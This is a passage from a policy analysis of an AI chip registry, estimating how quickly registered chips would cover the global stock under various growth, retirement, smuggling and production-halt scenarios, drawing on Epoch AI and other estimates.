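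By contrast, the share of gun crimes involving the assault weapons themselves fell by between 17% and 72% across six cities, even though owners could keep their old ones. Many of these guns had probably gone to collectors and speculators, and criminals may have become less willing to risk losing a valuable gun to the police. High prices can therefore lead people to keep old goods without using them. For a chip registry, that would mean more chips in storage, which an inspector would still have to find because their owners could switch them on again.

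Manufacturers also responded before the ban took effect. Production of assault pistols in 1993 and 1994 was 69% higher than in 1990 and 1991, while total handgun production rose by 47%. Chipmakers may not be able to increase output as easily, since a few factories supply the whole industry. But if governments announced a registry a year in advance, buyers who wanted to avoid it could buy their chips before it took effect.

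### What might happen to old chips

No general chip registry seems to exist yet, so nobody has measured how one affects scrapping. The evidence from cars and magazines suggests that the effect depends on how much the rule burdens new chips. Registration alone would be a small burden for most owners. If it added $400 to the cost of a $40,000 accelerator, a 1% increase, few data-center owners would keep an old chip to avoid it. Rules that restrict what registered chips may do would give owners a much stronger reason to keep old chips.

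An old chip is also less attractive than an old magazine. A magazine made before the ban held more rounds than any legal new one and cost less than $20. A legacy chip's only advantage over a new chip is that it is missing from the registry. It is slower, and its electricity costs 10 cents an hour, or almost $900 a year if it runs all the time.

That advantage could still be valuable to a company evading export controls or a government hiding a project from a treaty. How much extra they would pay for an old chip depends partly on how well the registry works. They have no reason to pay more if smugglers can easily divert new chips, but if the registry catches nearly every diversion, legacy chips become the main hidden supply and their price should rise. Good enforcement on new chips could therefore keep old ones in use longer.

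Scarce power and space have the opposite effect, because they give large data centers a reason to remove old chips that still work. But a removed chip leaves the stock only if its owner scraps it. If a hidden buyer offers more than the scrap value, the owner may sell the chip instead, and the exemption makes that sale easier. Together, the shortages and the exemption could move legacy chips from places that inspectors know about to places that they don't.

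A hidden buyer also needs power, but how much depends on the number of chips. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings can supply, while ten thousand would need about 10 megawatts. The exemption is therefore more likely to prolong the use of old chips in small hidden groups than in a large secret data center.

### If old chips retired half as fast

Suppose, as a pessimistic case, that legacy chips retire at 10% a year instead of 20% (d = 0.1 instead of d = 0.2). Under the first coverage formula, the part of the legacy stock still in service after t years is e^(−dt). After three years,

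at d = 0.2: e^(−0.6) = 55% of legacy chips remain

at d = 0.1: e^(−0.3) = 74% remain

An inspector looking for every legacy chip would have about a third more to find. The difference increases with time, and after seven years half of the legacy chips would remain instead of a quarter.

Coverage changes much less if the stock is growing quickly. If 100 chips are in service when the registry opens and the stock grows 2.5-fold each year, there are 1,563 after three years. Legacy chips make up 55 of those, or 74 if they are retired more slowly, so coverage is 96.5% or 95.3%. The next table repeats the calculation for slower growth. Its figures are calculated rather than observed, and they assume that slower retirement doesn't change the size of the total stock.

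| Growth of the stock per year | Coverage after 3 years, d = 0.2 | Coverage after 3 years, d = 0.1 | Years to 90% coverage, d = 0.2 / d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 26% | 11.5 / 23.0 |
| 1.3 times | 75% | 66% | 5.0 / 6.4 |
| 2.5 times | 96.5% | 95.3% | 2.1 / 2.3 |

At the fastest growth rate, halving the retirement rate delays 90% coverage by less than three months. Starting the registry a year late is more harmful, because it roughly triples the unregistered share at a given date, while three years of slower retirement multiply it by 1.35. Delayed scrapping would be the larger problem only if growth nearly stopped.

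Halving the retirement rate would probably also require old chips to become much more valuable. If chip owners responded to prices as car owners do, and the elasticity of −0.7 held for large changes as well as small ones, legacy chips would have to become 2.7 times as valuable (2^(1 ÷ 0.7)). An increase of 80%, like the one for handgun magazines, would reduce the retirement rate from 0.2 to about 0.13. With an increase of 10%, 57% of legacy chips would remain after three years instead of 55%. Chip owners may respond quite differently, so these figures give only a rough idea of scale.

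The number of hidden buyers also limits how much an exemption could slow retirement. If about 20 million legacy chips retired at an initial rate of 20% a year, owners would scrap about 4 million a year. To halve that, they would have to keep or sell 2 million of them. The smuggling estimate that Tavenner cites is 450,000 chips over two years, or 225,000 a year. Even if hidden buyers took that many legacy chips that were due to be scrapped, the retirement rate would fall only from 20% to about 19%. The effect on overall coverage would be negligible, but 225,000 chips a year would go to the owners a registry is meant to expose.

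Governments could weaken the incentive by ending the exemption when a chip changes hands. A draft of the 1994 American gun law would have similarly required people to register later sales of exempted weapons, but Koper and colleagues report that Congress dropped the requirement to win more support. Under such a rule, a cloud company could keep its old accelerators unregistered but could not legally sell them without registering them.

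Enforcement should also be easier than it was for magazines. Customs officers could seldom tell when a foreign factory had made an unmarked magazine. If TSMC's identifiers work as nacicankaya describes, an inspector could check a chip against the factory's list to see whether it was made before the registry began.

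## How fast registered chips would become most of the stock

Growth in the stock raises the registered share of chips more than scrapping old chips does, even if an exemption keeps some old chips running longer. The earlier calculations mostly assumed that the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Estimates of past sales provide a test of that assumption and a way to calculate how a registry opened a few years ago would have filled up.

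### A test on Nvidia's past sales

Epoch AI has estimated the total computing power of all Nvidia data-center GPUs in service for each quarter up to the end of 2024. It started with Nvidia's revenue and divided it among chip models according to the mix in known AI data centers, which account for about a fifth of the spending. It then subtracted the chips that would have failed by each date, assuming an average life of five years. The totals are in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and an H100 provides about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

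If a registry had started recording every new Nvidia chip right after the fourth quarter of 2021, 2022 or 2023, all the chips already in service would have been legacy chips. Dividing their computing power by the total for late 2024, 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, gives the largest share that legacy chips could still have had by then. The shares and waiting times in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's totals.

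| Registration begins after | Stock at the start (10²¹ FLOP/s) | Legacy share in late 2024, at most | Quarters until half the stock is registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2021 | 0.33 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Q4 2022 | 0.85 | 22% | 5 |
| Q4 2023 | 1.42 | 36% | 3 |

After three years, then, a registry would have covered at least 91% of Nvidia's computing power, and after one year about 64% or more.

The true legacy shares would be a little lower, because some of the old chips had left service by late 2024. Allowing for the decline of the older generations in Epoch AI's series lowers each share by less than two percentage points. That decline follows from the assumed five-year life, so it isn't evidence of how long chips last. The assumption has little effect on estimated growth, since the stock still grew by a factor of 2.3 a year when the researchers tried average lives of three and nine years.

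Retiring old chips contributed little to the result. Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, supplied 87% of the computing power of the company's chips in late 2022 and only 21% two years later. Its share fell because owners kept their A100s and bought a great many H100s. The combined computing power of Ampere chips rose slightly over the same period, from 0.74 to 0.82 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

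The coverage formula would have come fairly close to the table's figures. With growth of 2.3 times a year and five-year lives, it gives legacy shares of 43% after one year, 18% after two and 7% after three, compared with 36%, 22% and 8.5% in the table. It is closer over three years than over shorter periods because growth was uneven. In this series the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2022, 1.7-fold in 2023 and 2.7-fold in 2024, so a registry that opened just before the slow year would have needed five quarters to reach half coverage instead of three.

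That slow year may partly be an error in the estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer way of dividing up Nvidia's revenue, based on what the company told investors about each quarter's products and on reported chip prices. The newer quarterly estimates, combined with the older series for pre-2022 chips, give an Nvidia stock of about 0.6 million H100e at the end of 2022, 1.7 million at the end of 2023 and 5.0 million at the end of 2024. On these numbers, the legacy share at the end of 2024 would be 34% for a one-year-old registry, 12% for a two-year-old one and 7% for a three-year-old one. The two sets of estimates nearly agree except for the two-year-old registry, which would have covered 78% of the stock on the older estimates and 88% on the newer ones.

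### Adding Google, Amazon and the rest

Counting other companies' chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for all the main chip designers since 2022 add up to about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a total of roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, and estimates that the stock tripled that year. A registry that opened at the end of 2024 would therefore have covered about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, and one that opened a year earlier would have covered about 92%.

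These percentages are somewhat too high because the data leave out some older chips. The estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI considers the gap minor and puts the other manufacturers' share of production in early 2024 below 10%, but by its own estimates for that quarter, Amazon, AMD and Huawei accounted for about 25% of the computing power sold. If their share was also 25% before 2024, and the pre-2022 Nvidia chips are included, the registry would still cover most of the stock, about 63% after one year and 88% after two.

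Chips also start running some time after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A chip sold the day before a registry opens may start running three months later without ever being registered. If coverage is measured by running chips, a three-month installation delay delays every milestone by about three months.

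### Why the growth estimates differ

Epoch AI has published growth rates between 2.5 and 3.3 times a year for all AI chips. It got the 3.3 figure by fitting a trend to the computing power sold in each quarter since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s and quarterly additions were growing roughly sixfold a year, so the trend is steeper than the growth that came afterwards.

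In October 2026, Epoch AI analyzed the period since 2024 separately and found that quarterly additions had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The quarterly sales estimates agree well with this, rising from 0.92 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.89 million in the third quarter of 2025, a factor of 2.6 a year.

After a surge, the stock can grow faster than sales for a while, because each new year's sales are large compared with everything sold before. This is how the stock could triple in 2025 while new installations grew only 2.7-fold. The difference should since have narrowed. The stock rose from 6.9 million to 20 million H100e in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times that, the stock will reach about 53 million by the end of the year, 2.6 times its size a year earlier. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data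 Insights* also put the growth of computing capacity over a year at 2.6 times. So 2.5 is a reasonable starting rate for both sales and stock for a registry opening in January 2027.

It is harder to judge whether growth will stay at that rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between product generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next chips, called Rubin, but had not recorded any sales of them by July.

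Spending gives another way to estimate growth. The biggest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and according to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these imply growth of 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3), and Epoch AI expects between twofold and threefold. With five-year chip lives, a registry of new chips would reach 90% coverage after 3.0 years if growth is twofold and after 2.1 years if it is threefold.

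Spending probably can't rise by 70% a year for long. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of everything the world produces, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing quickly after 2026. Even if spending stopped rising, better chips would still make each year's purchases about 1.3 times as powerful as the previous year's. Spending would have to fall by nearly a quarter each year for the computing power of new shipments to stay constant.

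### Three possible futures

The next table gives the years a registry would need to cover half and then 90% of the stock if shipments keep growing at 2.5 times a year, slow to 1.3 times or stop growing altogether. In the rows for computing power, shipments grow 2.5-fold a year until the registry opens and change pace on that day, so the registry starts with a young stock like the real one. If A is the rate of shipments when it opens, g their later growth rate and L the service life, then after t years (up to year L)

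registered = A × (e^(gt) − 1) ÷ g

legacy = A × (1 − e^(−0.916(L − t))) ÷ 0.916

The past growth rate is ln 2.5, or 0.916. If shipments stop growing, the registered amount is A × t. All the figures are calculated.

| Annual growth of shipments after opening | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, none | 0.93 / 2.66 | 1.06 / 4.36 | 1.08 / 5.18 |
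| Computing power, 1.3 times | 0.84 / 2.51 | 0.94 / 3.81 | 0.95 / 4.26 |
| Computing power, 2.5 times | 0.69 / 2.02 | 0.75 / 2.42 | 0.75 / 2.47 |
| Number of chips, 1.2 times | 1.30 / 2.61 | 1.53 / 4.25 | 1.55 / 5.03 |

A registry would cover half of the computing power within about 13 months in every case, because past growth has kept the stock young.

The time registered chips would take to reach 90% of the stock is much less certain. For the most likely service lives of five or six years, it is about two and a half years if growth continues and more than four if growth stops. Service life barely matters when growth is fast, but if growth stops, each extra year of service life adds more than nine months. An official who promises a legislature that a registry will be nearly complete in two and a half years is therefore assuming that the AI industry's spending will keep growing.

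The timing of a slowdown also matters. Suppose chips last five years, and shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year through 2027 and 2028 and then level off. A registry that opened in January 2027 would cover 85% of the stock by the end of 2028 and reach 90% in mid-2029, only about a month later than if growth had continued. A registry that opened in January 2029 would start with a large stock of unregistered chips, and shipments would no longer be growing to dilute it. It would not reach 90% until about May 2033, almost four years after the registry that opened two years earlier.

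This weakens the argument that a registry can wait because fast growth would let it catch up. That works only if the growth continues after the registry opens, and nobody can be sure of that several years ahead.

### Why the number of chips lags behind

Computing power has recently grown mainly because chips have become faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold per quarter rose 2.9-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, while the number of chips sold rose only 1.2-fold, from 2.25 million to 2.70 million. The average chip sold rose from 0.6 to 1.4 H100 equivalents (H100e) in computing power.

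Google's chips may be a more extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with 2 million H100e of computing power. The earlier estimates for the same quarter of 2025 add up to about 780,000 TPUs and 0.8 million H100e. If the two estimates are comparable, computing power rose 2.5-fold in a year while the number of chips hardly changed. However, chip numbers can vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Broadcom's shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

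If a registry had opened at the start of October 2024, a year later it would have contained about 70% of the computing power sold since 2022 but only 53% of the chips. It would have had no record of who owned the other 47% of chips.

The last row of the scenario table projects this forward. It starts from the 19.3 million chips sold from 2022 to September 2025 and assumes that each quarter's chips retire at the end of their service life and that annual sales grow by a factor of 1.2. With five-year lives, a registry would take about a year and a half to cover half of the chips, twice as long as it would take to cover half of the computing power with 2.5-fold growth. Covering 90% of the chips would take more than four years. Coverage would come sooner if chip numbers grew faster, and the estimate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites allows for growth of up to twofold a year.

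Inspectors looking for small groups of old chips should expect progress closer to the bottom row.

### If chip production stops

If governments halted chip production, coverage could rise only as owners retired legacy chips. Coverage on the day of the halt would then matter far more than the registry's planned completion date.

Nobody knows when, or whether, governments would do this. They might act if AI systems began doing most AI research themselves, because development could then speed up faster than regulators could respond. The next table uses two illustrative dates for the halt, mid-2028, which leaves little time to prepare, and mid-2030. It shows the share of computing power that would be in registered chips on that day, assuming chips last five years. The slower-growth columns assume shipments grow 30% a year from January 2027.

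| Registry opens | Halt in mid-2028, growth of 2.5 times | Halt in mid-2028, growth of 1.3 times | Halt in mid-2030, growth of 2.5 times | Halt in mid-2030, growth of 1.3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 75% | 64% | 97% | 88% |
| January 2028 | 37% | 24% | 91% | 70% |
| January 2029 | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

If the halt came in mid-2028, opening the registry in January 2028 instead of January 2027 would cut coverage by about half. If the halt came in mid-2030, the same delay would reduce coverage by only 6 percentage points with fast growth, but by 18 points with slow growth. Coverage by number of chips would be lower. If the stock in January 2027 has about the same age mix as in late 2025, and chip sales grow 1.2-fold a year, a registry opened that month would contain about half of all chips in mid-2028.

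After the halt, coverage would improve very slowly at first. The next table shows coverage under two of these registries after a halt in mid-2028, assuming growth of 2.5 times a year until then and, as before, a chip life of exactly five years.

| Registry opens | Mid-2028 (halt) | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 75% | 77% | 80% | 89% | 100% |
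| January 2028 | 37% | 38% | 39% | 44% | 61% |

The start would be slow because past growth would leave most legacy chips only a few years old at the halt, and few would be near retirement. The registry opened in January 2027 would not reach 90% until the summer of 2031, two years later than if production had continued. The January 2028 registry would gain only two percentage points in the first two years after the halt, and its last legacy chip would retire in January 2033.

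Even this may be too optimistic, because owners retire working chips mainly to make room for better ones. With no new chips to buy, they would have good reason to keep every chip that still worked. If they lost chips only to breakdowns, and registered and legacy chips broke down at the same rate, coverage would not rise at all. A government planning for a halt should therefore assume that coverage will stay near its level on the first day for several years, unless inspectors find the unregistered chips.

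Chips that owners had not yet installed would be another difficulty. With growth of 2.5 times a year, about a fifth of the stock would have shipped in the three months before the halt. The same proportion, 4 million of 20 million H100e, was probably still waiting for installation at the end of 2025. A registry that began at the factory would include these chips, but one that relied on data centers to report chips once they were running could miss a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

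## What a late start leaves unregistered

Three years after opening, a registry of new chips would be missing a little under 4% of the world's AI computing power, whether it opened in 2027 or 2029. But with the later start, that share would contain six times as much computing power, because the total stock would be so much larger. A government worried about hidden training runs needs to know how much computing power would be unregistered and who would hold it.

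### How much computing power the registry would miss

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will sell about 33 million in 2026, 81 million in 2027 and 203 million in 2028. With retirements at d = 0.2 from the start of 2026, about 46 million of the 53 million sold by the end of 2026 would still be running in January 2027.

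The next table shows how many legacy chips are in service on the day a registry opens and how many are still running three years later, when 55% (e^(−0.6)) would be left. In the last two columns, sales growth slows to 1.3 times a year from January 2027. All figures are calculated from Epoch AI's sales estimates and these assumptions.

| Registry opens | Legacy chips, growth of 2.5 times | Left after 3 years | Legacy chips, growth of 1.3 times | Left after 3 years |
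|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 46 million H100e | 25 million | 46 million H100e | 25 million |
| January 2028 | 113 million | 62 million | 90 million | 49 million |
| January 2029 | 279 million | 153 million | 140 million | 77 million |

Even a registry that opened in January 2027 would be missing 25 million H100e in January 2030, more than all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. A two-year delay would multiply the unregistered amount by six, or by three if growth slows.

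The actual growth rate may lie between these two. In a study of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, which implies growth by a factor of about 2.1 a year. The 2026 figure is consistent with the sales projection, since it would give Nvidia about 70% of the projected 33 million.

### What 1% of the chips could do

One percent of 20 million H100e is 200,000 H100s. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In practice, chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed:

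200,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁹) = 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

8-bit arithmetic doubles the H100's peak speed, so the same run would take about 37 days if utilization stayed at 40%. The 2025 treaty draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and 200,000 H100s could reach that limit in three and a half hours with 16-bit arithmetic.

A registry missing 1% of the 2025 stock could be missing the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, which a few years ago would have been more than any AI company needed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's entire computing capacity at about half that, 103,000 H100 equivalents, at the end of 2023, when the company was already selling GPT-4. OpenAI's capacity grew to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

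But 200,000 chips scattered among hundreds of owners can't perform this run until someone gathers them, powers them and connects them with a fast network. Doing so is possible, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists xAI's Colossus with 200,000 chips, but Colossus is one of the best-known buildings in the industry. According to Epoch AI, an AI data center draws roughly twice the rated maximum power of its chips. The table applies that ratio to three generations of Nvidia chips, using Epoch AI's figures for their speed and power.

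| Chip (first year of large sales) | Chips needed for 200,000 H100e | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 634,000 | 510 megawatts |
| H100 (2023) | 200,000 | 280 megawatts |
| B200 (2025) | 79,000 | 190 megawatts |

Any of these sites would be far larger than 10,000 H100e, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can pick out a data center. To stay below that size, the owner would have to split 200,000 H100e among more than 20 buildings and train across all of them, with slower connections and probably much lower utilization.

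Breakdowns would be another problem. At the rate Meta recorded with its 16,384 H100s, a training run on 200,000 would stop about every 15 minutes. Large companies have learned to cope with this, but they have spare parts and can call Nvidia's engineers.

The table shows another reason not to start late. A registry opened in 2022 would have exempted mostly A100s, while one opening in 2027 will exempt a great many B200s and their successors. Hiding the same amount of computing power takes an eighth as many B200s as A100s, and well under half the electricity.

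### Three meanings of "permanently untracked"

People who want an early start sometimes warn that chips sold before a registry opens will stay untracked forever. This warning could mean three things, and a delay does much more lasting harm under some of those meanings than under others.

Most legacy chips will wear out or become obsolete without ever entering a new-chip registry. A cloud company might run 50,000 H100s until 2030 and then shred them. The registry would never list those chips, but the gap would matter only until they were destroyed. The one lasting problem is that some owners may falsely report chips as scrapped, unless governments certify the destruction of old chips as well as new ones.

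Other legacy chips left their known owners before anyone kept records. An inspector may find the original invoice and an empty rack but not know where the chips are now. A later census won't help unless the present owner comes forward. These chips could stay hidden for the rest of their working lives, and after that nobody could confirm that they were gone.

A chip's history may also stay unknown after its current owner registers it. Suppose a registry opens in January 2028 and an owner in Malaysia declares 5,000 B200s bought second-hand. Inspectors can visit and confirm that all 5,000 are there, but they may not be able to find out whether the chips spent 2027 in another country or what someone trained on them. This loss is permanent, because no later search can recreate records that nobody kept. It matters less for preventing future training runs than for investigating past ones. A model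 trained in secret in 2027 would still exist in 2028, even if every chip used to train it had been registered by then.

The three groups differ greatly in size. The chips that will retire unrecorded are nearly the whole legacy stock, 46 million H100e in January 2027. The chips whose history is lost are those from that stock that changed hands without a record and later came to light, and there seems to be no estimate of their number. The chips that nobody can trace are a much smaller group, and smuggling estimates are the best guide to its size.

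### The missing chips are not a random sample

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and comparable to what xAI had.

Nobody could count these chips directly, so the researchers estimated the number. They first listed every public allegation of chip diversion to China made in indictments and journalists' investigations in 2024 and 2025. These allegations covered roughly 157,000 chips with 282,000 H100e of computing power. Two cases, involving Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that computing power. The researchers then adjusted for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. Their median estimate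 was 530,000 H100e.

For the other estimate, the researchers looked at the market for smuggled chips inside China. Reporters had found dozens of sellers and described some of their deals, so the researchers multiplied a plausible number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a plausible number of chips per seller (about 200 to 12,000 a year). They then added an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers, and arrived at a median of 700,000 H100e.

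The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses. For the first, the researchers assumed that outsiders detect about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second is the product of two very uncertain numbers, so its range extends up to 2.3 million.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, gives a lower median of 452,000 H100e, with a range of roughly 194,000 to 1.35 million. This estimate isn't really independent, because it takes its 2024 figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose method Epoch AI also borrowed for its market estimate. The medians differ mostly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which have about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.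 A single news story can also change these estimates a good deal. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

Customs data provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If smuggled chips account for the roughly $3 billion difference, and cost as much per H100e as those in the Supermicro case, they would come to about 180,000 H100e. This estimate covers only one route, so it is consistent with a total several times as large. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted diverted chips in six months of government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

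If the true amount of smuggled computing power is near 290,000 H100e, investigators have probably already heard of most of the smuggled chips. If it is near 1.6 million, more than 80% of that computing power has never appeared in a public case, and nobody has a name to start investigating from.

The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate, equal to 660,000 H100e, belong to people who bought them knowing that the United States had banned the sale. Missing a random 3% of chips in a census wouldn't be a serious problem, because the five largest owners would hold most of them, probably missed through clerical errors, and places such as universities would hold the rest. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which would have provided about 70% of that year's smuggled computing power, so the smuggled stock is younger than one might expect. At d = 0.2, about 300,000 H100e of it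 would still be running in January 2030, and probably more if the owners keep the chips longer because they are hard to replace.

There are two reasons to worry less about smuggled chips. First, much of the trade is in small lots. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, so no single buyer is likely to control more than a fraction of the total. Second, ChinaTalk doubts that the chips would work well in a large cluster, since Nvidia wouldn't service them.

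The other reason is that these chips are hidden from the American government but perhaps not from the Chinese one. Selling them isn't illegal inside China, where the trade is open enough for reporters to interview the sellers. If China joined an agreement and ordered owners to declare their chips, it could probably find many of the smuggled ones. They would be hardest to trace if the United States and its allies ran the registry alone.

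Most chips with no publicly known owner aren't smuggled. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of computing power to "Other" customers, a category that excludes large cloud companies, leading AI developers and Chinese buyers. Epoch AI can't identify most of these customers, but a supplier's records would.

### Chips outside the registry's reach

A registry that relies on TSMC's factories and on American chip designers will not list chips that China makes for itself, no matter how early the registry opens. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main producer of these chips, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with 880,000 H100e of computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed very high production (two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027) and still put Huawei at 4% of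 Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Chinese companies had made chips with about 904,000 H100e of computing power by the time of ChinaTalk's estimate. Huawei made about 700,000 of that, and firms such as Alibaba and Baidu made the rest. Adding Huawei's 2026 output brings the total to about 1.8 million H100e by January 2027, or nearly 4% of the 46 million then in service.

Huawei's future chip output depends mostly on memory. It has been using up a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei might make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. On very optimistic assumptions about China's memory factories, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. So the unregistered share from this source will probably shrink while the amount keeps growing.

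H100 equivalents probably overstate how good Huawei's chips are for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. But memory speed matters more for running finished models, and by that measure Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028, compared with 1% in H100 equivalents.

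An earlier registry might have recorded some of these chips. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found that TSMC had made its processors. If TSMC had been reporting the identifier of every AI chip it made, those processors would have a factory record. Huawei's newer models depend much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so the opportunity to record Huawei's chips through TSMC is disappearing.

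Chips outside the registry may still be in data centers large enough to observe. Epoch AI has studied Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center in the United States. Governments that could not register Huawei's chips could still monitor data centers of that size.

A registry of owners also wouldn't show who rents the chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers rent about 1 million H100e in data centers abroad, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips.

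### Better algorithms on old chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Someone with a fixed stock of legacy chips can therefore do more with them each year, even as some break down.

Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of a each year, and the old chips retire at d = 0.2. After t years, compared with the first day,

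what the old chips can achieve = aᵗ × e^(−0.2t)

Algorithms only have to improve by 22% a year (a = 1.22) to make up for the retired chips. If they improve twofold each year, the surviving chips can achieve 4.4 times as much after three years as the whole group could at the start. With threefold yearly improvement the figure is 15 times, and with fivefold it is 69 times. The twofold, threefold and fivefold rates are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

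Measurements of how fast the cost of a given result falls vary widely. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. That decline reflects cheaper chips and smaller profit margins as well as better algorithms, and it applies to running finished models rather than training them, so 900 is not a suitable value for the formula. Still, it suggests that a group of old chips could become much more useful within three years.

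However, new methods may suit new chips better than old ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power measured in H100e grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have better memory and communication as well as higher speed, so an old chip may be further behind at running agents than its H100e figure implies.

The computation used in the largest training runs has also grown about fivefold each year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest run three years after one of Grok 4's size would use 125 times as much computation as Grok 4, or about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

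Three years later, about 110,000 of the same 200,000 H100s would be left. Repeating the original Grok 4 run on them would take 133 days. If algorithms had improved threefold each year, training an equally capable model would take about five days. But matching the largest run of that year would take 45 years, because its developers would have the better algorithms too.

Which comparison matters depends on what governments fear. If they worry that a secret project will overtake the leading companies, old chips become less of a threat every year. But a model can be dangerous without leading the world if it has a particular ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and a fixed group of old chips gets closer to producing such a model each year.

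A halt to AI development would remove much of the reassurance. The leading companies would stop making larger models, while a hidden group could keep improving its algorithms unless governments also stopped that research. FLOP limits would also become less strict over time, since a run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model each year. A stock of unregistered chips that seemed tolerable at the start of a halt might not be five years later.

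### What an earlier start would have prevented

If a registry opened in January 2028 instead of January 2027, and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be missing 75 million H100e in January 2030. Companies would have sold about 25 million of those before 2027, so the earlier registry would be missing them too. They would have sold the other 50 million during 2027, when the earlier registry would have recorded them. If the registry opened in January 2029, it would be missing 228 million H100e, nearly 90% of which would have been recorded with a January 2027 start.

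A census could register most of the chips missed because of the delay, since the largest cloud companies would own most of the chips sold in 2027 and would have little reason to hide them. The lasting damage would come from chips that disappeared before the census.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, or 3.0% and 3.7% of the computing power sold in those years. If the share stayed in that range, they would take about 1 million more in 2026 and between 2.4 and 3.0 million in 2027. Epoch AI doesn't predict that smuggling will keep growing. Investigators have broken up several large operations, and the United States has relaxed some of its export rules, so buyers may need smugglers less.

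On these assumptions, a registry that opened in January 2027 would be too late for nearly 2 million smuggled H100e. For the 2.4 to 3.0 million that might disappear in 2027, it would have a serial number, a first buyer and, if sellers reported honestly, a last known owner. These records would not stop a determined smuggler, but an inspector would know within months, instead of years, whom to question. The registry would also preserve the ownership history of the chips sold that year, which a later census could not recover.

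Starting the registry earlier would do little about Huawei's chips, whose registration depends on China's participation, and would not help with chips that have already disappeared. Together, these two groups could total between 3 and 4 million H100e by January 2027, assuming that smuggling kept pace with sales in 2026. That is 7% or 8% of the stock, and more than 15 times the computing power of Colossus if its 200,000 chips were all H100s.
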